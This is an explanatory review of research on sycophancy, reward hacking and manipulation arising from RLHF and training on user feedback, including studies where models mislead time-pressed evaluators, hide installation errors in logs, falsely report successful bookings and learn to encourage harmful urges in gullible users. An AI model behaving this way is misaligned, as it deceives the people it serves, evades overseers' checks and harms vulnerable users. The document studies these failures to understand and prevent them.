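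The team tested the reward model used to train Claude 2, Anthropic's assistant at the time, on the same choice. That reward model was trained on human votes for helpfulness and AI judgements for harmlessness. It scored convincing agreement above a bare correction in 95% of cases. It usually scored an explained correction above agreement, but at the hardest of eight difficulty levels it scored agreement higher 45% of the time.

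The 95% figure is a poor measure of a preference for falsehood. Each agreeing reply was the best of 4,096 drafts, chosen by another reward model, whereas the corrections were short statements that a person had written without giving reasons. Much of the difference may reflect a preference for detail. The 45% figure comes from a fairer comparison, although the agreeing replies still had the advantage of being selected from 4,096 drafts.

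Selecting for approval with this reward model reduced sycophancy on two tests, but by less than it could have. The team applied best-of-N, with N up to 32, to an earlier model trained only to be helpful. As N grew, the chosen replies gave in less often to a user's wrong suggestion and less often repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. The same reward model chose even less sycophantic replies when the team prefixed each conversation with a short exchange in which the user asked for the truth.

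A harder test used the most difficult misconceptions and a generator instructed to be sycophantic. Given 4,096 drafts to choose from, a judge that always preferred the truth would have chosen a sycophantic reply for about 25% of these misconceptions, while the Claude 2 reward model chose one for about 75%. So for roughly half of them, a truthful draft was available but the reward model scored a sycophantic one higher.

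During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model increasingly tailored its feedback to the user's tastes and repeated users' mistakes about poems more often. Best-of-N with the same reward model had reduced the repetition of mistakes, so whether it rose or fell depended on the optimisation method as well as the reward model's scores. Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training contributed to it. These results are for models from 2023 and show what one company's reward model favoured.

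### Agreement with users who are wrong

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated justified from unjustified agreement. They used an AI grader to label each user claim as valid, invalid, contested or one of several other types, and to place each reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The grader matched the majority verdict of three of the researchers on 275 of 299 test replies.

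They applied it to conversations from HH-RLHF, Arena and Community Alignment, a collection of judgements by annotators in five countries. The first three columns of figures below cover agreement of any kind. The last two count pairs in which exactly one reply agreed with the user when it should have objected.

| Dataset | Preferred reply more agreeable | Preferred reply less agreeable | Margin, in points | Only the preferred reply wrongly agrees | Only the rejected reply wrongly agrees |
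|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 8.8% | 6.4% |
| Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 10.9% | 8.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 6.6% | 6.5% |

Raters often had good reason to prefer the more agreeable reply. When the user made a valid factual claim, the margin was 14.5 points in HH-RLHF and 14.2 in Arena. In all three datasets, the preferred reply was also less likely to challenge a user who was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that human feedback trains models to flatter because annotators generally like agreement.

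That conclusion is fair for agreement in general, but the small margins understate how much raters favour wrong agreement. In most pairs, either both replies wrongly agreed or neither did, so raters' choices between them can't show whether they prefer wrong agreement. In pairs where exactly one reply wrongly agreed, raters chose that reply about 58% of the time in HH-RLHF, 55% in Arena and 50% in Community Alignment, which is a slight preference in the first two datasets.

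These percentages are rough. They pool very different requests, and the two replies in an Arena pair usually come from different models, so a wrongly agreeable reply may win because its model writes better. The grading is also noisy. When the team repeated it with two other AI graders, every grader found a positive overall margin in every dataset, but any two graders gave the same verdict on which reply was more agreeable, or whether they were level, for only 54–61% of pairs. Random errors tend to make a preference look weaker, so the true preference may be somewhat stronger.

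### How the rating task changes the votes

The datasets differ most on moral questions. When a user made an invalid claim about right and wrong or about other people, the preferred reply was more agreeable by 23.4 points in Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but less agreeable by 2.3 in Community Alignment.

In one of the paper's examples of moral sycophancy, a tenant plans to destroy a landlord's ratings with reviews from several accounts, after the landlord ignored black mould until the tenant's daughter fell ill. A sycophantic reply expresses sympathy and says that other tenants should know. A better reply also expresses sympathy, but recommends a single honest review and distinguishes it from fake ones.

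Arena visitors ask their own questions and vote for whichever reply they like. HH-RLHF raters played the part of a user and picked the more helpful reply. Community Alignment annotators chose among four replies for a project about differences in values, which may have prompted them to consider the other side of a dispute, such as the landlord's. An Arena visitor with a grievance has no such prompt. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest this explanation, which is plausible.

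However, the questions differed as well as the task. Arena has more invalid claims than HH-RLHF, and the largest share of users who signal that they don't want to be contradicted. Preferences for agreement are stronger when users give such signals. For valid claims, Arena voters favoured agreement by 21.8 points when they seemed closed to criticism and by 13.4 when they invited it. For invalid claims, voters who invited criticism favoured correction by 3.5 points.

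People were not reliably more careful when the stakes were high. In HH-RLHF, the margin fell from 12.5 points for low-stakes claims to 2.9 for high-stakes claims, but in Arena it rose from 7.8 to 16.3.

The Community Alignment procedure does not seem to fix the problem everywhere either. Among its American annotators, the preferred reply to an invalid factual claim was more agreeable by a margin of 10.1 points. For contested claims that users made about themselves, the preferred reply was less agreeable by 14.2 points. Some of this variation is probably chance, since the team reported results for any category with more than 100 comparisons. In a category of about 100 comparisons, with half the pairs tied, chance alone could move the margin by about 13 points in either direction. To separate the effect of the task from that of the questions, a team would have to give the same pairs of replies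 to people working under different instructions.

### Personal profiles in the prompt

Some unwarranted agreement arises without anyone voting on the reply. Many assistants place a description of the user, or excerpts from earlier conversations, before each new message. In a separate experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages written to tempt an assistant into validating a false or distorted claim. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the supposed user directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points.

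The agreement rate rose for every model, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). A profile of a different person made little difference, and a long conversation about mathematics and science reduced agreement slightly. Long personal conversations raised it by roughly two points, even when they were someone else's. The profiles were synthetic and the messages were tailored to them, so the effect in ordinary use is probably smaller.

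The experiment shows that a developer who finds a sycophantic reply in a product can't assume that users' votes caused it. Profiles could also amplify the effect of selecting for approval. The models wrongly agreed in about 22% of cases on average without a profile and about 29% with one. Starting from the higher rate, the same positive reward tilt would increase wrong agreement about a fifth faster, according to the formula for light optimisation pressure. But the models differed far more from one another than they changed in response to a profile, with rates without a profile ranging from 0.2% to 48%, so how developers build a model seems to matter more than what it is told about the user.

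### Advice about one's own conduct

Most requests in preference datasets are about facts or tasks, but Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied personal advice in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026). Across 11 leading models, AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the user described deceptive or illegal behaviour. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single interaction with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict.

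A preprint of the same title, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), describes the comparison between models and people in detail. The team took 2,000 posts from a Reddit community where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. In every case the community had voted that the writer was in the wrong. The models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of cases.

Random verdicts would also have cleared about half of the writers, so this figure alone can't distinguish flattery from poor moral judgement. The team also compared the models with newspaper columnists and popular Reddit commenters on ordinary requests for advice, without selecting the cases by verdict. The human advisers endorsed the user's actions 39% of the time, and the models did so 47% more. The advisers probably reflect American norms.

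The preprint also reports two of the experiments, with 1,604 participants. In one, people read about a dispute in which Reddit users had blamed the writer, then read an AI reply that either took the writer's side or agreed with the Reddit users. They answered questions as if they were the writer. In the other, people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight rounds with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. The table compares participants' answers for the sycophantic and non-sycophantic versions, on scales from 1 to 7.

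| Effect of the sycophantic version | Reading about a dispute (804 people) | Discussing one's own conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.04 points (62%) | +1.04 points (25%) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 points (−28%) | −0.49 points (−10%) |
| Rated quality of the replies | +9% | +9% |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. The effects barely changed when Cheng and colleagues controlled for personality, demographics and attitudes to AI, so they were not limited to an obviously vulnerable group. The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person in the dispute less often, which may be why participants saw less need to repair the relationship.

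This study is the most direct evidence that approval can reward harmful advice, since the replies that people rated higher also made them less willing to apologise. The harm is better established for the written disputes, because the community had judged the writer to be at fault. For the participants' own conflicts, the researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous cases and nobody knew who had been at fault, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The study also measured only what people said they would do and did not track what happened to their relationships.

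Each participant saw only one version of the reply, so the ratings are closer to a thumbs-up than to a comparison vote. Someone who saw both replies side by side might have noticed that one ignored the other party. People who hold the filter view could add that the participants knew they wanted support and got it. Defenders of the incentive view would expect participants to lower their ratings after hearing the other side of the story, which the experiments did not include.

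### Do people reward agreement more when they wrote the request?

The author-coupling conjecture holds that people reward agreement more when they wrote the request themselves. Raters who judge a stranger's question have no view of their own to defend. People who wrote the request may hold the mistaken belief that a reply corrects, so the correction looks wrong to them. Disagreement may also threaten their self-image, and Cheng and colleagues cite research that people value seeing themselves as generous and honourable.

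There is a reasonable case for the opposite effect, that people judge answers to their own messages more strictly than paid raters do. A man who wants to invest his savings in a friend's restaurant will lose money if the advice is bad, while a rater will lose nothing. He also knows facts about the friend and the restaurant that he left out of his message. This effect might occur wherever mistakes have quick and obvious consequences, as they do for someone about to run a piece of code.

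The older studies are consistent with the conjecture that raters judge differently when they wrote the prompt, but they don't test it. Most of the people who rated InstructGPT had not written the prompts, and their approval went with greater truthfulness. Sharma and colleagues used crowdworkers rather than the users who held the misconceptions, expecting this to make the votes more reliable. The crowdworkers still sometimes chose responses that agreed convincingly with a misconception, so having written the prompt can't be the whole explanation.

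The Meta comparison gives mixed evidence on whether people favour agreement more when they judge replies to their own questions. Arena voters do judge such replies, and they showed by far the largest preference for agreement with invalid moral claims. Across all requests, however, HH-RLHF had a larger margin than Arena, both for agreement in general and for wrong agreement. Arena voters who invited criticism also tended to favour correction when they were wrong. Wanting to be told one is right may therefore matter more than having written the question.

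The experiments by Cheng and colleagues are weak evidence against the conjecture. People who discussed their own conflict and people who read about somebody else's both rated sycophantic replies 9% higher. The evidence is weak because the readers had to imagine themselves as the writer, and because they read a single reply while the other group held a conversation.

A direct test would show the same pairs of replies to the person who wrote the request and to a stranger, and compare how often each chose the sycophantic one. Even a modest difference could change the outcome of training. Suppose that strangers chose the sycophantic reply 45% of the time and the people who wrote the requests chose it 55% of the time (the figures are invented). On average, the sycophantic reply would score about 0.2 lower than the other reply among strangers and about 0.2 higher among the people who wrote the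 requests. A company that measured preferences with hired raters would expect training to reduce sycophancy, but would see it increase after training on its users' thumbs-up clicks.

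## What happens when raters cannot check what they approve?

In 2017, OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot to grasp a ball by showing people pairs of short video clips and asking which came closer to the goal. The robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which let the evaluators judge depth (OpenAI, *Learning from human preferences*, 2017).

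The robot's evaluators wanted a grasp and voted for what looked like one, unlike some raters, who favour agreement even when they could notice the error. The robot began with random movements, and training reinforced whichever ones won votes, so it had no plan to fool the evaluators.

Suppose a text generator answers a hard question 100 times. Five replies are correct, 80 contain errors that raters notice, and 15 contain errors that they miss. The raters want only correct answers and approve every reply in which they see no mistake, so they approve 20 replies, 15 of them wrong. If the developer retrains the generator to imitate the approved replies, approval rises from 20% to 100%, but 75% of the new replies are wrong in ways the raters can't see.

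Accuracy also rises in this example, from 5% to 25%, because selection removes the visible errors. On an easier question, with 60 correct replies, 30 visible errors and 10 hidden ones, it would rise from 60% to 86%. Honest raters are therefore still useful when they miss some errors. But their votes reward a well-hidden mistake as much as a correct reply, and the mistake may be easier to produce. The generator may be unable to find the right answer but still able to make a wrong argument flow better, which is largely a matter of style. In that case, it can gain approval only by hiding its errors.

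### An experiment with paid evaluators

Wen and colleagues tested this in 2024 on two tasks where they could independently check whether the output was correct. One was the programming task from the first section, which used problems from a set called APPS. In the other, based on a reading test called QuALITY, the generator chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice.

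The generators were Llama 2 for the reading task and DeepSeek-Coder for programming, each with 7 billion parameters, which was small even for 2024. The team first trained them to imitate good answers, then applied reinforcement learning. For the reading task they tried two reward models, a task-specific one trained on people's verdicts on answers and arguments of the same kind, and a general one trained on Arena votes. For programming they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they used the two simplest tests instead.

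People then judged the outputs for 250 questions per task without knowing which version of the generator had produced them. The 35 evaluators for the reading task were native English speakers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and had three minutes per item. The team had used practice items to screen both this group and the ten students who judged the programs. It also paid more for correct verdicts, so the evaluators had good reason to judge accurately.

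| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. It fell by 1.8 points with the general reward model, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that reanalyses the result. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators ended up less accurate than chance.

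Carelessness doesn't explain the change. The reading evaluators used their full three minutes both before and after RLHF. The programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained generator's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, so the averages weren't driven by a few gullible people. The programming result is statistically the weakest, with ten evaluators and a p-value of 0.049.

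Wen and colleagues also trained generators directly on the oracle reward. Correctness then improved, and evaluators accepted wrong outputs far less often than after training on the imperfect rewards. So whether reinforcement learning misleads people depends on the reward. But approval rose only slightly or fell, partly because the oracle reward didn't encourage good explanations in the reading task and evaluators marked themselves unsure. A developer who compared the two kinds of training by human approval would therefore have chosen the one that misled evaluators more.

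### How wrong outputs won approval

The reading generator invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but its inventions became more convincing. Before RLHF, they were sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and evaluators noticed. When the trained generator argued for a wrong answer about open-access journals, it supplied paragraphs of economic statistics laid out as quotations, and an evaluator gave the statistics as a reason for agreeing. The trained generator also picked real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer. Its arguments were more consistent than those of the earlier version, which sometimes set out to defend one answer and ended up defending the other.

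In programming, the trained generator's wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, even though those tests were not used in training. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full test set, while the earlier version's program for the same problem passed 58.3%. The evaluator found the mistake in the earlier program because its structure was clear. After RLHF, wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators gave up reading them and relied on tests. These programs also contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

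Programs that pass two easy tests are likely to pass a few more easy tests. This modest generalisation was enough to raise the share of wrong programs that people accepted by 18 percentage points. It needed no model of the evaluator's mind, and the reward did not include readability or the evaluators' habits.

A developer may miss the problem in spot checks because they are reading the same persuasive output as the raters. The team also tried a probe, a small classifier applied to a model's internal activity. In earlier research, a probe scored 99.3% at recognising bad programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, where guessing would score 50%. A similar probe did little better than guessing on the generator trained with RLHF.

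### Did the experiment resemble ordinary RLHF?

The evaluators had the passage on screen and could in principle check everything, but a passage ran to about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which nobody can read carefully in three minutes. The correct answers came from people with no time limit. The study therefore measures what happens when raters lack time, and it doesn't show whether the arguments would have misled the same people if they had half an hour. Wen and colleagues say that more and less capable evaluators still need to be tested.

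The programming reward also made hidden errors likely, because a program earned full marks for passing two easy tests, however badly it did on the rest. The team chose this reward because evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. It approximates hurried raters reasonably well, but a company that can run dozens of tests automatically would have no reason to train on only two of them.

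In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) make a more damaging criticism of the reading task. They examined the original code and found that neither reward model received the passage during reinforcement learning, so neither could distinguish true claims about it from false ones. The generator received only the first few hundred tokens. They asked GPT-4o to compare the shortened passages with the full ones, and it judged that about 88% of the training passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question.

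Under these conditions the generator had little chance of learning to answer correctly. In their reruns of the original set-up, it gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time and attached its persuasive argument to whichever letter that was. This is an extreme version of the hard question in the invented example, with almost no correct replies to reward over wrong ones.

Chandna and colleagues then repaired the general-reward version by giving the full story to both the generator and the reward model, switching to the newer Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and having the generator reason before answering. Their prompts also describe a checker that marks whether each quotation appears in the story. This time, accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%, though their appendix gives 36% to 70%.

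In a reply printed with the LessWrong version of the critique, the original team says it deliberately left the passage out of the reward model's input. They argue that real people cannot check a long article for every answer, so the reward model should not be able to either. They point out that they never instructed the generator to deceive or rewarded deception as such, and that popular training software commonly shortens inputs. They accept that intention is a matter of degree. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never mentioned these choices. That is slightly too strong, because a table in the appendix lists the reward model's inputs without the passage, but a reader of the main text would not have guessed that it was left out. Chandna and colleagues add that the earlier experiments which inspired the design gave judges other help, such as verified quotations.

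The critics are right that the reading experiment doesn't represent a competent company's training process, which would normally let the generator see the document it is answering questions about. But the result is still informative about cases where the reward cannot depend on the truth. Real people with the passage in front of them accepted many more wrong answers after the generator was trained, and the critique gives no reason to doubt that measurement.

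Chandna and colleagues' rerun also has gaps, since it tested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluation. They attribute the reward hacking (pursuit of the score at the expense of the goal) entirely to the missing information. But when they withheld the information again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance and no longer fell. They define reward hacking as requiring accuracy to fall while the reward rises, so by their definition the reward hacking did not return, and the choice of model or the prompts must matter too. Their definition also excludes a generator that becomes more persuasive at constant accuracy, which is close to what the original study found and which only people judging the outputs could have detected.

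The critique weakens the programming result least. Chandna and colleagues estimate that shortening cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and that a cap on program length may have encouraged dense code, which could explain part of the loss of readability. They did not retrain on this task, and they say they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect. However, the programming setting also had the fewest evaluators and the most artificial reward.

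### Later tests

The repaired experiment is a small test of a better-equipped judge. A reward model that had the story and a way to check quotations led the generator towards correct answers, even though it had learned to judge quality from general votes. This suggests that access to evidence matters more than having a perfect rater, at least where the evidence is short enough to show the judge in full and quotations can be checked exactly against it.

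*Machine Bullshit* (2025) measures four kinds of misleading language, including unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading someone with literally true statements. After RLHF, evaluators gave more than 80% of replies the top rating, which the paper reports as a 48% increase. On a benchmark called Marketplace, all four kinds of misleading language became substantially more common. One would expect satisfaction and misleading language to rise together if evaluators can't detect such language, but training could also have taught the generator a smoother style that raised both. The result is therefore weaker evidence of deception than a count of wrong answers that people accept.

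Another way to help a judge is to have models argue against each other. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that this helps in training on AI feedback, where a model gives the judgements instead of people.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) models the general problem mathematically. An AI system acts, and a rater sees only part of what happened. The rater forms a belief about the rest and votes according to how good the outcome seems under that belief. With unlimited votes, RLHF selects whatever behaviour seems best to the rater on average.

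Write $J(\pi)$ for the true average value of a way of behaving $\pi$, and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ for its average value as it appears to the rater. The two differ by the rater's mistakes:

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = J(\pi) + \bar{E}^{+}(\pi) - \bar{E}^{-}(\pi)$$

Here $\bar{E}^{+}$ is the average amount by which the rater overestimates the outcome, and $\bar{E}^{-}$ is the average amount by which the rater underestimates it. If training produces behaviour that looks better to the rater than the truly best behaviour but is worth less, the rater must be overestimating more than for the best behaviour, underestimating less, or both, because no other term in the equation can account for the difference.

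Lang and colleagues describe two possible failures, deceptive inflation and overjustification. In deceptive inflation, the system looks better while the rater overestimates it more. In overjustification, the rater underestimates the system less, but the system does less good than it could have, for instance because it spends effort on proof that nobody needs. They compare this to a doctoral student who uses a whole weekly meeting to document last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next week's. They prove that at least one of the two failures must occur whenever RLHF misses the truly best behaviour, provided that the same events always look the same to the rater.

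Their main example is a software assistant that must install a graphics driver and then CUDA, a toolkit that depends on it. The rater sees only a log. A working driver alone is worth 1, and both together are worth 11. If the CUDA installation fails and the log shows the error, the outcome is worth −4. The assistant can also add a short command that hides error messages, and a failure hidden this way is worth −5.

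Suppose the second installation succeeds half the time. When the log lists the driver and nothing after it, the rater thinks it equally likely that the assistant stopped there (worth 1) or hid a failure (worth −5). The rater therefore values such a log at −2 on average, which is better than the −4 for a log that shows the error message. The left half of the table gives the resulting averages.

| Behaviour | True value (50% success) | Apparent value (50% suspicion) | True value (10% success) | Apparent value (90% suspicion) |
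|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA, hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

Logging errors honestly has the highest true value, but RLHF selects hiding them because that looks best to the rater. This is deceptive inflation, and the rater overestimates the value of the behaviour by 1.5 on average. It happens even though she already suspects concealment half the time. RLHF would select honest logging only if she put the chance of a hidden failure above five in six. In experiments with simulated raters, the learned behaviour switched at exactly the predicted level of suspicion.

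Telling raters to trust less can replace concealed failures with wasteful displays of effort, called overjustification, as the right half of the table shows. If the installation succeeds only one time in ten, the assistant should stop after the driver. But a very suspicious rater takes the silent log as a sign of a hidden failure and scores it at −4.4. RLHF then selects a visible attempt that will probably fail, worth −2.5, because the attempt shows that the assistant isn't hiding a failure.

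If the rater knew exactly how the assistant behaves and reasoned perfectly from that, the gap between appearance and truth would close, because she would know how often a task has failed when the log shows no errors and would score it accordingly. Real raters don't know exactly how the assistant behaves, and its behaviour changes during training, so even a belief that was accurate at the start can go out of date.

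A developer could instead try to correct for what raters don't see. Lang and colleagues did this in four toy cases where ordinary RLHF failed, using the simulated rater's exact beliefs. The corrected version found the best behaviour in three, although they attributed one of these successes to luck. It failed in the hiding case above because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. A developer therefore can't learn from any number of votes how much the rater prefers one to the other. With real people, a developer would also have to estimate their beliefs, which differ from person to person.

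The theory fits the experiment by Wen and colleagues fairly well if we count lack of time as a limit on what the evaluator can see, so that a test she never ran is like an error message she never saw. But Lang and colleagues assume that what the rater sees depends only on what happened, and they set aside systems that report on their own work, such as an asset manager that assures its client of gains that don't exist. This omission matters for text, because a chatbot reports on its own work whenever it describes a source or says it has booked a table. The rater's evidence is then partly the generator's own writing, as it was for the evaluator who trusted the invented statistics.

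## Can training on user reactions teach a model to manipulate users?

The generators that Wen and colleagues trained won approval by changing what evaluators believed about a single answer. A system that interacts with the same people repeatedly could also change what they want, or which of them keep using it.

A news website can raise its click rate by learning which articles its readers like, by getting them to like the articles it already has, or by boring readers who rarely click so that they leave. Only the first method serves the people who were reading at the start. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for changes that an algorithm causes in its own audience. For instance, an outlet that publishes inflammatory articles may attract readers with extreme views and lose moderate ones.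 Individual readers can change too, since people tend to find a fake news story more accurate if they have seen it before.

Such changes aren't always bad. A therapist's job is to change people, and a good argument may change what someone wants. But training may produce whatever changes raise the score, whether or not the person would endorse them.

### Hidden incentives

Whether a system learns to change its audience depends partly on how far into the future its training counts results. A recommender rewarded only for the current click gains nothing from making a reader easier to please next week. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive to influence readers hidden in such cases, because influence would bring more clicks later but the training method never rewards it. They tested whether a developer could reveal this incentive by accident.

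In one test, a simple learner plays a game against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point now and raises it by one point in the next round. Training counts only the current round, so the learner should never cooperate, and with the basic algorithm it almost never did. Population-based training runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. When this was added, large populations often learned to cooperate, although the reward was the same as before. One likely reason is that learners that had cooperated earlier were now receiving the point for it, so the procedure copied them. Another algorithm that counts only the current round kept cooperating in three of five runs even without population-based training.

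The team also simulated a news recommender whose readers become more interested in the topic of whatever article appears at the top, and use the service less if they dislike it. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also moved readers' interests faster and further. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader remained. The team built this drift into the simulation, so the result is about training methods and doesn't show how real readers behave.

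A company could reveal the same incentive without using this algorithm. If it trains each version of a chatbot on single replies but keeps whichever version retains the most users over a month, it also selects for long-term influence. Krueger and colleagues tried a remedy called context swapping, which rotates learners among separate audiences so that none benefits from its own earlier influence. This worked well in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

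### A two-step example

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies systems that can change the preferences they are supposed to satisfy. In one of its examples, Alice asks an assistant to help her eat healthily. Suppose the assistant sends her a message on each of two evenings, and she rates each message out of 10 (the ratings are invented). She would give an encouraging message a 6. On the first evening, she would give a soothing message that tells her not to worry about her diet only a 4, because she asked for the opposite. But that message would ease her concern, so she would give a similar one a 10 on the second evening.

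| Ratings the developer adds up | Two encouraging messages | Two soothing messages |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's ratings as she gives them | 6 + 6 = 12 | 4 + 10 = 14 |
| Both messages judged by her original views | 6 + 6 = 12 | 4 + 4 = 8 |
| Both messages judged by her final views | 6 + 6 = 12 | 10 + 10 = 20 |

If the developer adds up the ratings as they arrive, the assistant scores higher by changing what Alice wants than by giving her what she asked for. Recommenders that maximise total clicks add up feedback in the same way. In standard RLHF, people rate a reply after reading it, which Carroll and colleagues compare to judging it by the person's final views. If the reply has swayed the rater by then, through flattery or an air of authority, its rating goes up.

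One possible solution is to judge everything by Alice's original views, which is roughly what a developer does by fitting a reward model once and then freezing it. But the assistant would then hold her to those views even if she later changed her mind for good reasons. If she had started with an unhealthy attitude to food, the assistant would score best by preserving it.

Looking only one step ahead would also have helped Alice, since encouragement scores higher on the first evening, by 6 to 4. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, an AI system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. This loses 100 points at the first step and gains 100 at each later one, so it produces a net gain only from the third step. But a short-sighted system has no reason to avoid clickbait, which gets a click now and reduces trust later. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

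Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found that each either rewarded undesirable influence in some example or was impractically cautious. One of their own proposals accepts influence only if every version of the person, before and after the change, would prefer the result to no intervention. In one example, the only behaviour that meets this condition is doing nothing. They also point out that the mathematics can't always separate good influence from bad, because the same numbers can fit a different story in which the influence seems welcome. A developer therefore has to decide which version of a person's preferences to use.

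### Training on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024; published at ICLR 2025) tested what a language model learns from users' reactions. The researchers started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot model that Meta had already trained to be safe, and had language models play the users.

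In each round, the chatbot held conversations that began from situations it had not seen before, drawn from about 128,000 the team had prepared. A second model, usually another copy of Llama, rated each reply from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The team labelled the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, then trained the chatbot on them with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from individual examples labelled good or bad. This suits thumbs data because users of a product seldom see two replies to the same message. The retrained chatbot produced the next round's conversations, and the team repeated the process until ratings stopped rising.

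| Setting | The user's situation | What raises the rating | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Feels a strong urge to do something harmful, such as stealing or taking drugs | Support for the urge | To encourage the behaviour, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking | Wants a flight, hotel room, table or ticket, but the booking tool fails out of sight | Hearing nothing about an error | To claim success, carry on as if nothing had happened, or talk the user out of booking |
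| Advice on risky acts | Is unsure whether to try something such as smoking or gambling | Going ahead, because the user then enjoys it | To leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals an ideology | Agreement with that ideology | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before training, the chatbot was almost entirely safe, though it gave some unsafe advice on risky acts and tended to agree with users about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. On the worst therapy topics, the share of harmful replies reached 100% for users who rewarded them. One simulated user, a pharmacist with a gambling habit, was thinking of selling medication from her workplace to pay for lottery tickets. The trained chatbot called her plan clever and told her to watch the inventory so that nobody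 would notice.

This result is striking because KTO explores only through random variation, and safety training had made the highest-rated replies rare. Williams and colleagues suggest that KTO picks up small differences among acceptable replies and pushes the model further in whichever direction raised the rating. They got similar results, though more slowly and less reliably, by training the model only to imitate the best conversations, much like the retraining loop described earlier.

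The four settings involve different kinds of influence. In therapy talk and politics, the simulated users' wishes were fixed and the chatbot learned to satisfy them. In booking, it gave users a false belief. Only the advice setting resembles Alice's case, because there the chatbot changed what users did and therefore how they felt later. Williams and colleagues call all of this feedback gaming because they think it exploits flaws in people's reactions rather than lastingly changing their preferences. They also tried conversations of up to ten steps, which might give slower influence time to work, but training became unstable and harm did not increase significantly compared with one or two steps. The experiment therefore shows that a chatbot can learn to exploit users' weaknesses, but not that it can learn to reshape users' preferences over time.

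### How the chatbot found the gameable users

In the basic experiment, every user rewarded harmful behaviour. This is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would rather hear a difficult truth. The team therefore split the therapy users into two groups. Gameable users gave high ratings when the chatbot supported their harmful urge, and the others did so when it discouraged the urge. Notes in the chatbot's memory described gameable users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

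Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while treating the other 98% appropriately. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the gameable share shrank.

Suppose, for illustration, that gameable users rate harmful replies 9 and sound replies 5, while other users rate them 2 and 8. If the chatbot can't tell the groups apart, giving everyone harmful replies earns a higher average rating than giving everyone sound ones only when more than 60% of users are gameable. If 2% are gameable, sound replies average 7.94 and harmful replies 2.14. But a chatbot that can tell the groups apart can average 8.02 by giving harmful replies only to the gameable users. Targeting them in this way raises the average rating however few of them there are.

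The average would rise by 0.08 points, which the developer could easily miss. The number of gameable users probably matters more than their share, since the chatbot needs enough examples to learn the pattern. If 2% of users were gameable, a product with ten million users would have 200,000 of them.

A chatbot might find such users only because its notes call them gullible. To test this, Williams and colleagues varied the clues in a population that was half gameable:

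- When they removed the notes but left fairly clear signs in the user's message, the chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster than before.
- When the signs in the message were subtle, it struggled to distinguish the groups from one message but managed with two turns of conversation.
- When both groups opened with identical messages, it had to find out through conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.
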